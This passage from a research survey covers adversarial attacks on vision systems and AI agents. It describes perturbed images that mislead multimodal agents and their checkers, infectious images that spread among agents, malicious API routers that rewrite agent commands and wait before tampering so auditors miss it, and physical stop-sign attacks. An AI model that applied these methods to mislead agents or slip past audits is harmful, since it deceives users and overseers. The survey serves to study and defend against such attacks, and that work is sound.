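| YOLOv5 | 25 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 30 | 0 | 80 |
| YOLOv5 | 35 | 0 | 100 |

The 10% rate for YOLOv5 at 25 miles per hour needed an extra term that smooths the pattern, and without it the rate was zero. Each figure comes from only ten runs, so the percentages are rough. The jump is still striking compared with the change in the detectors. On YOLOv5, for example, the average rate of missed frames rose from 41.0% to 62.3%. This is the threshold effect again, because the outcome depends on whether the tracker is following the sign when the car reaches its braking distance.

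The redesigned attack also kept working when Wang and colleagues changed the tracker's limits and the strength of the brakes. Its success rate averaged about 98% across six combinations at 35 miles per hour, even though one tracker setting kept an existing track alive for 40 missed frames. Such a long run of misses is unlikely, so the tracker probably never started a track. It needed three or four consecutive detections to do so, and if the detector finds the sign in 10% of frames, the chance of four in a row is one in 10,000.

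The original attack also caused violations in those six combinations, at an average rate of 18%. Wang and colleagues also tested a printed T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians. The original version caused a collision in about 47% of simulated runs, compared with 82% for the redesigned one. Rates measured on a detector alone are a poor guide to what the car will do, and they can either overstate or understate the attack's effect.

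### Agents as graphs

An agent built on a language model usually has several components too. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, draw such an agent as a graph in which each node is a component and each arrow carries one component's output to another. For every arrow e they measure

λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)]

where c is whatever passes along the arrow and E is the average over runs. In their tests, AdvIn(c) is 1 if a later component that followed c perfectly would carry out the attacker's goal, and 0 if it would not.

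If 80% of a captioner's descriptions point the agent towards the attacker's goal, and the policy model, which chooses the actions, follows half of them, the arrow from the captioner has a weight of 0.8 and the arrow from the policy model has a weight of 0.4. The difference between the weights measures how much the policy model blocks. Because the captioner's weight depends only on what comes before its arrow, researchers can replace the policy model without measuring the captioner again. However, that weight is only an upper limit on the damage and doesn't predict what a particular policy model will do.

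The tests covered 200 tasks on copies of a shopping site, a classified-ads site and a forum. The attacker was an ordinary user, such as a seller, who could change one picture in their own listing. The perturbation budget was 16/256 in the L-infinity norm, and the picture took up less than 5% of the page the agent saw. In some attacks, the attacker tried to make the agent get a fact about a product wrong, such as its colour or price. In others, the attacker tried to make it do something the user hadn't asked for, such as adding the item to the cart or leaving a comment.

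The tests used only tasks that an agent had completed without an attack, and each run started on the page with the attacker's picture. The success rates therefore do not account for the chance that the agent never opens that page.

In the main test, the agent read image captions from a public captioner whose weights the attacker had. Wu and colleagues used projected gradient descent to make the captioner produce a sentence of the attacker's choice, and 92% of the captions contained it. The attack achieved its goal in 31% of tasks with GPT-4o as the policy model and in 67% with the older GPT-4V. So GPT-4o acted on about a third of the false captions, even though it also received a screenshot that contradicted them. Wu and colleagues guess that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give less weight to untrusted inputs.

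Attackers without access to any component succeeded less often. They computed the perturbation on four CLIP encoders and hoped it would transfer. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, 38% of them were adversarial, and the attack succeeded in 19% of tasks. When GPT-4o saw only the screenshot, it succeeded in 10%.

A separate test shows that the screenshot was a harder route because shrinking the perturbed picture and adding competing information both weaken the attack. When the picture was 128 pixels across within a 2,048-pixel image, the attack succeeded 29% of the time with no text describing the picture and 13% of the time with accurate text about the original. For a 256-pixel picture within a 512-pixel image, the rates were 55% and 38%.

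An attacker can try to counter that dilution. *LAMP* (Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues, 2026) computes perturbations for a few of the images in a multi-image prompt. One term in its loss rewards attention from the clean images and the text to the perturbed images, so that a few altered images can disrupt how the model interprets the rest. This attack is related to the relay attack but is not an example of one, because the effect spreads within a single model.

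Wu and colleagues also added components that check the agent's work. Adversarial content can reach a checking model through the output it checks. In one design, an evaluator reviews the finished attempt and, if it rejects the attempt, writes advice for a second try. In the other, a value function scores several possible actions, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one. The table gives attack success rates (%) with GPT-4o and the public captioner. Without a checker, the rate was 31%.

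| Checker | Only the policy model attacked | Both attacked | Only the checker attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 25 | 36 | 8 |
| Value function | 26 | 38 | 8 |

A checker that receives only clean information blocks some attacks, but one that receives the same false caption as the policy model appears to make things worse. The attacked evaluator approved more of the attacker's results, rejected some good attempts and gave advice that led towards the attacker's goal. The evidence that such a checker makes things worse is weak, since the difference between 31% and 36% is only 10 tasks out of 200. The 8% in the last column is better evidence that a checker creates a new route for attacks, because in that test the policy model received false information only through the checker.

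### Images that spread among agents

In a chain, an error passes each component once. If agents store what they receive and send it on again, one perturbation can keep spreading. *Agent Smith* (2024) tested this with simulated agents that talk in pairs about pictures. Each agent has a language model that accepts images, a record of its last three chats, and an album of ten pictures. In every round, the program randomly divides the agents into questioners and answerers and pairs them up. A chat then goes as follows:

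1. The questioner writes a short plan based on its recent chats.
2. A CLIP encoder picks the picture from the questioner's album that best matches the plan.
3. The questioner asks a question about the picture and sends both to the answerer.
4. The answerer replies and stores the picture in its own album, which drops its oldest picture if it is full.

Whatever the agents have been talking about, an infectious picture must make the encoder select it for almost any plan, the questioner ask a harmful question, and the answerer give a harmful reply. The attack added up a loss for each of these three effects over 512 chat records from a separate simulation and changed the pixels to reduce the total. It used the weights of the encoder and of the agents' model, which was mostly LLaVA-1.5.

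If c is the share of agents carrying the picture, β the chance that a carrier passes it on when it asks a question, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round, then

dc/dt = ½ × β × c × (1 − c) − γ × c

The first term represents new infections, and the second represents recoveries. The first term is halved because only questioners send pictures, and each agent is a questioner half the time. The factor (1 − c) is the chance that the partner doesn't already have the picture.

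When almost nobody has the picture, 1 − c is close to 1, so the share grows if β/2 > γ, or equivalently β > 2γ. In that case, the share settles at 1 − 2γ/β however few agents had the picture at the start. Otherwise, the picture dies out. With β = 0.8, three quarters of the agents end up with the picture if γ = 0.1, and none do if γ = 0.4.

The equation also gives the time needed to reach a chosen share of N agents, starting from one carrier:

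T = 2/(β − 2γ) × (ln N + constant)

The constant depends on the share. Because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the population, population size has little effect. With perfect transmission and no recovery, infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

The simulations broadly matched this. With 256 agents, one initial carrier and a budget of 8/255, about 82% of the agents were producing the harmful text in round 16 and 98% in round 24, even when the agents' prompts encouraged varied conversation. Infecting one new agent per round by hand would have reached at most an eighth of the agents in 32 rounds. In the best-known run, nearly all of about a million agents had produced the harmful text before round 32. To save computation, that run began with the picture in 1,024 albums instead of one. By the equation, a single carrier would have needed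 about 14 more rounds.

Agents recover only because their albums are small. When the album held two pictures instead of ten, the share of agents producing the harmful text in round 16 fell from 85% to 44%, though it still passed 90% by about round 24. Recovery probably becomes rarer as the picture spreads, because an agent that receives it again before its old copy drops out doesn't recover. A fixed γ is therefore a simplification, and the threshold is most reliable for the early rounds.

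Some attacks failed below 8/255. The failures that the paper examines used a thin altered border around the picture instead of a pixel budget. In these cases, agents kept choosing the picture and passing it on, so β stayed high, but they no longer produced the exact harmful text. Many said something similar or added irrelevant words, which the test counted as failure. A picture can thus spread through a system without visible harm, and a monitor that looks only for harmful text would miss the agents passing it on.

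The attack also worked when half the agents used a different model, InstructBLIP, but the attacker had computed the picture using both models. In another test, the infection rate fluctuated around 90% when the picture was randomly resized, flipped and JPEG-compressed. That test used a perturbation budget of 32/255 and a picture optimised to survive those changes. Neither test showed whether the attack would transfer to an unknown model.

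Random pairing matters even more. The infection grows exponentially because each infected agent meets a new partner almost every time. If the agents stood in a ring and talked only to their two neighbours, an infection starting from one agent could advance by at most one agent in each direction per round, and would take about half a million rounds to reach a million agents. Many working systems have fixed roles and exchange mainly text, so the image would not be passed on. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of spread is possible among identical agents that share and store images, but it provides little evidence of how common such systems are.

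Text can also spread, but each agent has to write it out again, whereas the picture in *Agent Smith* is passed on as an exact copy. An agent that reproduces each token with 99% accuracy will copy a 20-token string intact only 82% of the time. *Infecting LLM Agents via Generalizable Adversarial Attack*, a 2024 workshop talk, argues that spreading mainly requires an input that agents will repeat regardless of what else is in their memory. Its attack found such inputs in several settings where existing methods often performed poorly.

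Defenders can aim for this threshold by lowering β, raising γ or doing both. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does both by releasing a harmless picture that the encoder prefers to the infectious one. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* objects that all the agents then retrieve the same harmless picture, and proposes finding and deleting the infectious one instead.

### Attacks on perception, communication and reasoning

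At the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference, Zhou, Wu and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, compared attacks that enter a group of agents at different points. Their system has a master agent and six specialists, for jobs such as object detection and image segmentation. They write the output of an agent that has others below it as

o = f₃(f₂(Φ(outputs of the agents below)))

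where Φ combines the outputs, f₂ stands for communication and f₃ for reasoning. An agent at the bottom also has a perception stage, f₁, which takes in the image and the question. The attacker can interfere at any of the three.

The test used 5,984 questions about photographs. An attack counted as successful if the system got a question wrong after previously answering it correctly. With the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and ReAct, a common scheme in which agents alternate between reasoning and acting, the best perception attack succeeded 60.8% of the time. The best communication attack, which leaves agents waiting for one another, succeeded 65.0% of the time, and inserting misleading steps into an agent's reasoning succeeded 78.3% of the time. The corresponding rates for GPT-4o were lower, at 43.2%, 49.0% and 65.0%.

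Zhou and colleagues' results contain exceptions to their conclusion that reasoning is consistently the weakest layer. When the agents first wrote a plan and then carried it out, the blocking attack on Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeded 71.8% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the best reasoning attack.

The attackers being compared also differ in access. Someone who interferes with the agents' messages or reasoning, like a compromised relay, has far more access than someone who can only alter a photograph. The attacker with more access would probably succeed more often anyway, so the higher success rate doesn't show that a perturbation grows as it travels from the image to the reasoning.

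The perception attacks edit the picture's content, write text on it or reword the question, with no limit on the size of the change, so they are not adversarial perturbations in the usual sense either. In one example, the original question is which animal a woman is riding, and the correct answer is an elephant. The altered question is what colour horse she is riding, and the system answers brown. Some answers counted as successful attacks may be reasonable answers to a different question.

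The study's most relevant finding for relay attacks is that several agents made the same or compatible mistakes in 58.8% of failures after perception attacks, 49.8% after communication attacks and 58.4% after reasoning attacks. One agent could have misled the others, as in a relay. But the agents in each run used the same model, so several could also have made the same mistake independently. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could give one agent the altered picture and the rest the original, then count how many of the rest still got the answer wrong.

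## Laboratory tests of compromised relays

Most experiments with compromised relays, which perturb the data between two components, assume that the attacker also knows the network at the receiving end.

### A radio relay that alters what it forwards

Sagduyu and colleagues simulated a radio link that sends the gist of a picture. An encoder compresses a CIFAR-10 photograph from 3,072 values to 16 complex numbers (equivalent to 32 real numbers) and broadcasts them. The destination receives a weak copy of the signal directly. A relay halfway along receives a stronger copy, cleans it up with a small neural network and sends it on in a separate time slot. At the destination, one decoder uses both copies to classify the picture, and another uses them to rebuild it.

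Signal power in the simulation falls with the fourth power of distance, so each of the relay's links is on average 16 times as strong as the direct link. An honest relay raised classification accuracy by up to 42 percentage points, with the largest gains when the direct signal was weak. It therefore makes sense for the decoder to rely on the relay.

The compromised relay transmits

N(f(y) + α × δ(y))

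Here y is the signal that reaches the relay, f(y) is what an honest relay would send, and δ(y) is the perturbation. The constant α is 0.2. N rescales the sum so that its average squared value is 1, the same as for an honest transmission. The relay therefore can't overpower the message by transmitting at higher power, but it can give the perturbation a larger share of its power.

If δ(y) has the same power as f(y) and the two are unrelated, the perturbation makes up about 4% of the transmission, because 0.2² is 0.04. But the attack network also learns a gain that multiplies the perturbation. With a gain of 10, the perturbation would make up 80%. Readers therefore can't judge the perturbation's size from α alone, and Sagduyu and colleagues do not report the learned gain.

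The attack network has 51,000 parameters, about a quarter as many as the relay's honest network, and computes each perturbation in a single pass. It needs neither the correct label nor a gradient at that point, because the gradient computations take place during training. Training minimises a loss with three parts:

−H(p′) − KL(p, p′) + λ × P

Here p is the decoder's list of class probabilities with an honest relay, and p′ is the list during an attack. H is the entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally probable. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much p′ differs from p. P is the average squared size of the perturbation, and λ sets the penalty for making it larger.

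Suppose the decoder normally gives one class 99% and divides the rest evenly among the other nine. If the attack makes all ten classes equally probable, the entropy is 2.30 and the divergence 2.22, for a total of 4.53. If it lowers the original class to 1% and gives the others 11% each, the total is 6.73. The loss therefore rewards the relay for pushing the probability of the decoder's usual answer below the 10% expected from a random guess.

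At its strongest, the attack cut accuracy by 89.42% relative to accuracy with an honest relay. If accuracy with an honest relay was 80%, for example, the attack reduced it to about 8.5%, which is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The result is below chance for any starting accuracy up to 94.5%. Destroying the message would reduce accuracy from 80% to 10%, a relative loss of 87.5%, so the strongest attack was only slightly more damaging than that.

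The results with a higher λ are better evidence that a limited perturbation can work. Raising λ weakened the attack mainly when the radio signal was very noisy, and the attack remained effective at moderate and low noise. But besides changing the class label, the attack raised the average squared error of the rebuilt pictures by a factor of up to 3.8, which a viewer might notice.

The attacker knows the architecture and weights of the destination's decoder, and updates the attack network after each round of the system's training. The radio channels and the relay are simulated. Sagduyu and colleagues report no comparison with random noise of the same power or with an entirely different message, so it is unclear how much of the damage depends on the learned perturbation.

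### Attackers who transmit from outside

A relay sends the message and the perturbation together. If the radio channel halves the strength of the signal, it halves both, and their proportions stay the same. An outside transmitter has no such advantage, because its perturbation reaches the receiver through a different channel. The receiver gets

H₁x + H₂δ + noise

where H₁ is the channel from the legitimate transmitter and H₂ is the channel from the attacker. Each can weaken the signal or shift its phase, and may do so differently from one sample to the next.

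Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, simulated attacks on a network that recognises 11 types of modulation, or ways of encoding data in a radio wave. At low power, a perturbation computed as if it would arrive unchanged had almost no effect.

To see why, suppose a signal has only two values. The attacker wants to raise both, and only the sum of the two changes matters. The channel reverses the first value and reduces the second to a tenth of its size. The table compares three strategies with the same L2 budget of 1.

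| Strategy | Perturbation sent | Perturbation received | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the channel | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.07) | −0.64 |
| Reverse the channel's effect | (−0.10, 1.00) | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.20 |
| Favour the stronger value | (−1.00, 0.10) | (1.00, 0.01) | 1.00 |

The first strategy pushes the signal in the wrong direction. The second corrects the direction but puts nearly all its power into the value that the channel weakens most. The third multiplies the gradient by the channel (for complex signals, by its conjugate), which puts the power where it has the most effect. This strategy clearly outperformed the second in the simulations.

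The strongest version of the attack requires the classifier's weights, the exact signal at the receiver and the exact channel. Knowing the channel mattered more than knowing the signal. When the attacker knew the channel, a universal perturbation built from 40 previously recorded signals worked better than attacks based only on the channel's statistical distribution. A perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel, although one designed for both receivers could fool both. Kim and colleagues also assumed that the perturbation arrives in sync with the legitimate signal, which happens automatically for a relay but is hard for an outsider to arrange.

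An attacker without the classifier's weights has to train a surrogate, and location affects that too. *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) describes a device that listens for an existing broadcast and transmits only if the frequency seems free. The attacker tries to make the device mistake the broadcast for noise, but trains the surrogate on signals received at the attacker's own position, which differ from those the device receives.

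The peak success rate fell when the attacker moved away from the broadcaster while staying at the same distance from the victim. A mismatch between surrogate and victim explains only part of this drop, because an attacker as far from the broadcaster as the victim, and therefore training on similar signals, did worse than one at half that distance. The closer attacker's clearer signal seems to have produced a more useful surrogate, even though that signal matched the victim's data less closely.

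Adding hidden layers to the surrogate made almost no difference in this experiment, but in the modulation experiment, perturbations from a surrogate with one additional hidden layer were only about as effective at high power as those that ignored the channel. This may be because the listening device distinguishes only two classes and the modulation network eleven, but the two results don't support a general rule about architecture.

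### Between the camera and the detector

A camera's output passes through several parts before it reaches an object detector, and an attacker who controls one of them can alter every frame. At 30 frames per second, the compromised part has only 33 milliseconds per frame, so a universal perturbation, computed beforehand, suits it best.

*TOG* (2020) presents such a perturbation for real-time detectors. Applying it takes almost no computation during the attack. The paper's other attacks compute a perturbation for each image and can make all objects disappear, create false ones or change their labels, for example from a stop sign to an umbrella.

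The intermediary can be as simple as a sticker. *The Translucent Patch* (2020) describes a printed, partly transparent pattern for the camera lens, designed to hide every stop sign while leaving other objects detectable. It reduced the detector's average precision for stop signs by 42.47% in digital tests and 42.27% in physical ones, so printing the pattern and mounting it on a lens barely weakened the attack. Average precision reflects both missed signs and false alarms over a range of confidence thresholds, so these figures don't mean the detector missed 42% of signs. As the tracking experiments showed, a car's response also depends on whether the misses are consecutive. A pattern on the lens could cause consecutive misses more easily than one painted on a sign, because it affects every frame.

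An attacker can also add the perturbation later, inside the chip that runs the neural network. Sadi, Talukder and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, did this with malware or a hidden hardware circuit. A detector that checks images as they arrive from the camera would receive only clean ones. Sadi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on several networks in a simulation of the chip design and its software, not on a manufactured chip.

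### Vehicles that share what they see

Self-driving cars could see around obstacles by sharing sensor data. Raw data takes up too much bandwidth, so each car sends a feature map, the output of an intermediate layer of its network. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, studied what happens when one of the cars is malicious. The receiving car computes

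Z = G(m₁, …, mᵢ + δ, …, m_N)

where m₁ to m_N are the feature maps from N cars, i is the malicious one, and G merges the maps and draws boxes around objects. The attacker uses projected gradient descent with an L-infinity budget on δ. For each object that the receiver would normally detect, the loss favours a lower score for the correct class. Where the receiver would normally see only background, it favours a higher score for the most plausible object. The attacker can therefore hide real cars and create phantom ones with the same message.

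Tu and colleagues tested drones viewing simulated objects on a table, and cars with laser scanners in scenes reconstructed from real drives. Perturbations indistinguishable from normal variation in the messages severely degraded detection. A single attacker had less influence as more honest participants joined. The drones' system averages the feature maps, so a perturbation enters the average at half its strength with two drones and at a seventh with seven. Several attackers could partly offset this loss of influence by computing their perturbations together.

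Transfer attacks are much harder on feature maps than on images. A red pixel is encoded the same way for every image classifier, but the numbers in a feature map have no standard meaning across networks. Two networks trained in the same way on the same data may store the same information in a different order. For this reason, a perturbation computed on an ordinary surrogate had almost no effect.

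To fix this, Tu and colleagues trained the surrogate together with a second network, the discriminator, which tries to distinguish the surrogate's feature maps from the victim's. This assumes that the attacker can intercept the victim's feature maps, though not the sensor data behind them. The surrogate learns both to detect objects and to fool the discriminator, so its feature maps come to resemble the victim's. Perturbations then transferred much better.

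In these experiments, every car runs the same network. An attacker who buys one car and extracts its weights therefore has the weights of all the others, and may not need a surrogate.

The laser scanners produce ten sweeps a second, which leaves little time for a full search. Tu and colleagues started each search from the previous perturbation, shifted to account for the attacking car's movement. One gradient step per sweep was then enough for a strong attack.

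Later attacks are designed to do more than keep the perturbation's norm small. *GLST* (2026) describes PB, which keeps the characteristics of normal feature maps while misleading the detector. It also points out a weakness in systems such as Where2comm, which save bandwidth by sending only the regions that matter most for detection. An attacker can concentrate the perturbation in those regions, making the system more likely to transmit it and merge it with the other cars' data.

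### Car keys and radio fingerprints

Car thieves' relays are meant to forward the key's signal unchanged, but their hardware leaves traces. Amplifiers add noise, and digital equipment introduces small rounding errors and has its own clock speed. Joo and colleagues proposed in 2020 that cars check for these traces. Their detector, HODOR, measures four or five features of the signal, including its clock rate, its noise level and how sharply peaked its values are. It learns from 100 signals sent by the genuine key and rejects any signal that differs too much from them.

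In tests on a Kia Soul and a Volkswagen Tiguan, HODOR missed none of the simulated attacks and rejected the genuine key 0.27% of the time on average. But each type of attack was tested with 100 signals, so the true miss rate for any one type could be as high as about 3%. False rejections rose to about 1.3% with the key in a backpack and to 4% or 5% in an underground car park. A driver who unlocks the car there twice a day would be rejected on the first try about once every two weeks.

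In 2025, Ma and colleagues attacked neural networks of the kind used in newer fingerprinting systems. With full access to one network, they reduced its accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2% by adding a perturbation with 0.1% of the signal's power. Random noise of the same power had almost no effect. A thief has the harder task of making the system attribute its transmission to a particular device. A targeted perturbation with about 0.3% of the signal's power made the network attribute 71.6% of transmissions to the chosen device. With about 32% of the signal's power, that share rose to 98.9%.

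Together, these results do not demonstrate an attack on car keys. HODOR uses simpler classifiers on hand-picked features. Ma and colleagues tested networks that identify LoRa devices, which are low-power radios for sensors, and never transmitted their perturbations, as a thief would have to. However, a thief's relay would have an easier task in one respect, because a relay that records and resends the whole signal could alter it from the start. An outside attacker has to detect a transmission before interfering with it, and in the most realistic test by Ma and colleagues, the perturbation missed at least the first two of the eight repeated symbols that open each LoRa packet.

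HODOR's features would constrain such a relay. Joo and colleagues found that replaying a recording reproduces the key's clock rate but changes other features, because the equipment converts the signal to digital form and back. A transmitter built from identical parts would reproduce those features but have a slightly different clock rate. A perturbation would have to correct one of these errors without introducing the other.

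A thief might be able to fool some neural networks without a perturbation. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) tested a replay attack on a network that had learned to identify four radios in a laboratory. The attacker only recorded legitimate signals and replayed them, succeeding 95.96% of the time. The network had not separated the features of the radios' hardware from those of their surroundings and signals, which are easier to copy. Rejecting answers with low confidence did not solve the problem.

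### Whether the attacker could simply replace the message

Anyone who can add a perturbation to a message could usually replace the whole message instead, and against AI agents, replacement seems to be the better choice. Many coding agents reach their language model through an intermediary service called a router. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), routers help developers manage access keys, reduce costs and switch between models. The router can read and change everything that passes through it.

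Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, built a router that changes a single field in the model's response, such as a command or an edit to a file. The router then uses the customer's account to have the same model rewrite the surrounding text to match. On bug fixes for the web framework Django, the altered code passed the public tests but failed a hidden security test in 69.0% of cases. In a benchmark of general agent tasks, the attack misdirected the agent 89.1% of the time, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads.

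The agent carries out a false command exactly as written, so the router needs no gradient and no knowledge of how a neural network might misread its input. Stealth still matters, and it depends on how plausible the changes are and when the router makes them. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a router can replace the name of a software package with a similar one, or wait for a certain keyword or number of requests before it changes anything. An auditor who sends a limited number of test requests may therefore see only normal behaviour.

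Replacing a feature map is riskier for an attacker than slightly perturbing it. A malicious car could send a map recorded on another street, which would look normal by itself but contradict what the other cars see. Tu and colleagues argue that even when an attacker can send anything, small perturbations may be the most dangerous messages because they are hard to distinguish from honest ones.

How much this is worth depends on how long the attacker wants to go unnoticed. If each message succeeds with probability s and exposes the attacker with probability d, independently of the others, the expected number of successes before exposure is

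s × (1 − d) / d

Suppose a replaced message always succeeds but has a 50% chance of exposing the attacker, who can then expect one success before exposure. With a perturbation that succeeds only 60% of the time but has a 1% chance of exposure, the attacker can expect about 59. Replacement is still better in this example for an attacker who needs only one success, such as a car thief. Sagduyu and colleagues did not test whether a monitor could detect their relay, so their results can't be used to estimate d, the chance of exposure.

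A small perturbation can also preserve the parts of a message that the attacker wants to keep. Covering the lens with tape would hide stop signs more reliably than a translucent patch, but the car would probably detect a blocked camera.

Power limits favour small perturbations mainly for outside transmitters. An outsider can only add to the original signal, not delete it, so choosing the perturbation's direction well greatly reduces the power needed. In the most realistic test by Ma and colleagues, the universal perturbation succeeded with about 1.6% of the signal's power, while random noise of the same power caused almost no errors. Too much power can make the attack less successful. When the attacker in the listening experiment tried to make a broadcast look like noise, success first rose with power and then fell, because the perturbation had to cancel the broadcast and overshot when it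 was too strong.

A compromised relay could send an entirely different message at the same power, so its power limit is no reason to perturb the original instead. The reason to perturb is to make detection less likely. For example, the destination also receives a weak copy of the original directly and could compare it with the relay's version. A digital signature from the original sender would expose both replacement and perturbation, and Luo and colleagues propose one for the commands that agents execute. In the radio system, however, even an uncompromised relay changes the numbers it forwards, so a signature on the original numbers would fail without any attack.

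## Physical tests and evidence from deployed systems

A compromised relay changes data already inside a system, while an attacker at the roadside can change only what the camera sees. The printer, the light and the lens then alter the attacker's perturbation before it reaches the network.

### Printed photographs

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations survive being printed and photographed. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped the images out automatically, and gave them to Inception v3, the network they had attacked. The table shows the network's accuracy, in per cent, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that no longer fooled the network after being printed and photographed.

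| Attack | Clean images, photographed | Adversarial images, as files | Adversarial images, photographed | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step fast gradient sign | 79.8 | 36.3 | 36.4 | 12.5 |
| Iterated | 72.9 | 28.4 | 49.0 | 40.4 |
| Iterated, towards the least likely class | 71.1 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 72.2 |

The iterated attack was almost perfect on image files but the least effective after the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterated attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography easily destroy. Plain iteration also does worse than a single step when perturbations transfer between models. Choosing images on which the iterated attack had worked well did not help. When they used only images that the attack had made the network misclassify with at least 80% confidence, the network classified 60.0% of the photographs correctly,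 compared with 49.0% for randomly chosen images.

The viewing conditions in these tests made the attack easier. The camera pointed roughly straight at the page under normal indoor lighting, and software corrected the remaining tilt, whereas a car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles.

### The dispute over distance and angle

Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that this difference would defeat physical attacks. They printed perturbed stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to a few metres for a full-size sign. At 0.5 metres, the YOLO detector found 65% of the clean signs but only 29% of those perturbed with an iterated attack. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the perturbed ones.

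However, if a detector misses 72% of clean signs, an attack can only affect the remaining 28%. Some perturbations also worked better from farther away. When Lu and colleagues computed one-step perturbations on a sign classifier, which produced coarser patterns, the detection rate fell from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. Their results fit the narrower claim, which they also make, that a perturbation works best at a particular distance.

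One way round the problem is to compute the perturbation for many distances at once. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, did this for stickers on a stop sign. In the form that Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) later gave in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, their attack solves

minimise λ × ‖M·δ‖ + N(M·δ) + E[L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), target)]

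The mask M confines the perturbation δ to chosen parts of the sign, N penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and λ weights the penalty on large perturbations. Each xᵢ is a photograph of the sign under different conditions, and Tᵢ rotates and scales the stickers to match the sign's position in that photograph. The last term is the average loss for the label the attacker wants.

Black and white stickers designed to look like abstract art caused the classifier to classify the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 laboratory images and in 28 of 33 frames (84.8%) of a video taken from a moving car. Stickers that imitated graffiti worked in 10 of the 15 laboratory images. The stickers are large and easy to see, so the attack depends on people mistaking them for vandalism.

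*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, by Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, took the idea from flat signs to solid objects. Their method, expectation over transformation, chooses the colours on an object's surface by solving

maximise E[log P(target | T(x′)) − λ × ‖LAB(T(x′)) − LAB(T(x))‖₂]

Here x is the original surface pattern and x′ is the altered one. T is a random transformation that turns a pattern into a picture of the object at some distance, angle and lighting. LAB is a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see, so the second term limits how visible the change is.

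Suppose brightening one spot raises the log probability of the target by 4 from the front but lowers it by 3 from the side, while brightening a second spot raises it by 1 from both. An attacker who optimizes for the front view alone would choose the first spot. An attacker who uses expectation over transformation would choose the second, because it raises the log probability by an average of 1 across the two views, compared with 0.5 for the first.

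At each step, the program draws a batch of 40 views and follows the average gradient. This gradient is fairly simple to compute because each pixel in a rendered view is a weighted sum of pixels in the surface pattern, plus a constant. For objects they meant to print, Athalye and colleagues also varied the camera noise and the printer's colour errors.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" reports tests of a 3D-printed turtle designed to be classified as a rifle by Inception v3. In 100 photographs from various viewpoints, the network classified it as a rifle 82 times, as another incorrect class 16 times and as a turtle twice. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was classified that way in 59 of 100 photographs and correctly in 10. Physical perturbations can therefore survive changes of viewpoint, at least when the attacker has the classifier's weights. A perturbation generally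 has to be larger to work across a wider range of conditions.

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the videos of the stickered stop signs. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Evtimov and colleagues had cropped each image closely around the sign and shrunk it to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes most of the effect of distance. A detector, by contrast, has to find the sign, often draws its box slightly off-centre, and can use the surroundings.

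This is a sound criticism of the experiment, but the stickers had been computed for a classifier. Their failure on detectors shows poor transfer, and says little about stickers computed for a detector. Eykholt and colleagues made those the following year. YOLO v2 divides the image into 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each, or 1,805 in total. A single box above the detection threshold is enough to reveal the sign, so the new attack minimises

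max over all boxes of P(stop sign)

Outdoors, YOLO v2 missed the sign in 72.5% of frames when a printed poster covered it and in 63.5% when it carried stickers. The poster also made Faster R-CNN, which had not been used to create the attack, miss the sign in 85.9% of laboratory frames and 40.2% of outdoor frames.

Physical objects can fool detectors, but the attacks worked only up to about 30 feet (9 metres). In the simulated driving tests described earlier, a car at 30 miles per hour had to start braking about 15 metres from the sign, so a car that detected the sign before the attack took effect could still stop.

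### Roof patches, coloured light and stripes

Printing is no longer much of an obstacle when the attacker knows the model. In *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on detecting cars from the air, a printed patch on a car's roof worked nearly as well as the digital version, although it was less sharp and reflected ambient light. The undefended detector gave the car a confidence score of 0.01.

Other attacks need no printing. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes a test in which sunlight reflected from a round mirror made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. Another attack flickers LEDs too fast for people to notice, but a camera that captures an image line by line records stripes across the sign. A third uses reflective patches that look harmless by day and take effect in a car's headlights at night.

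Stripes can also mislead systems that measure distance with two cameras. Such a system finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted, called the disparity. The distance is

focal length × spacing between the cameras / disparity

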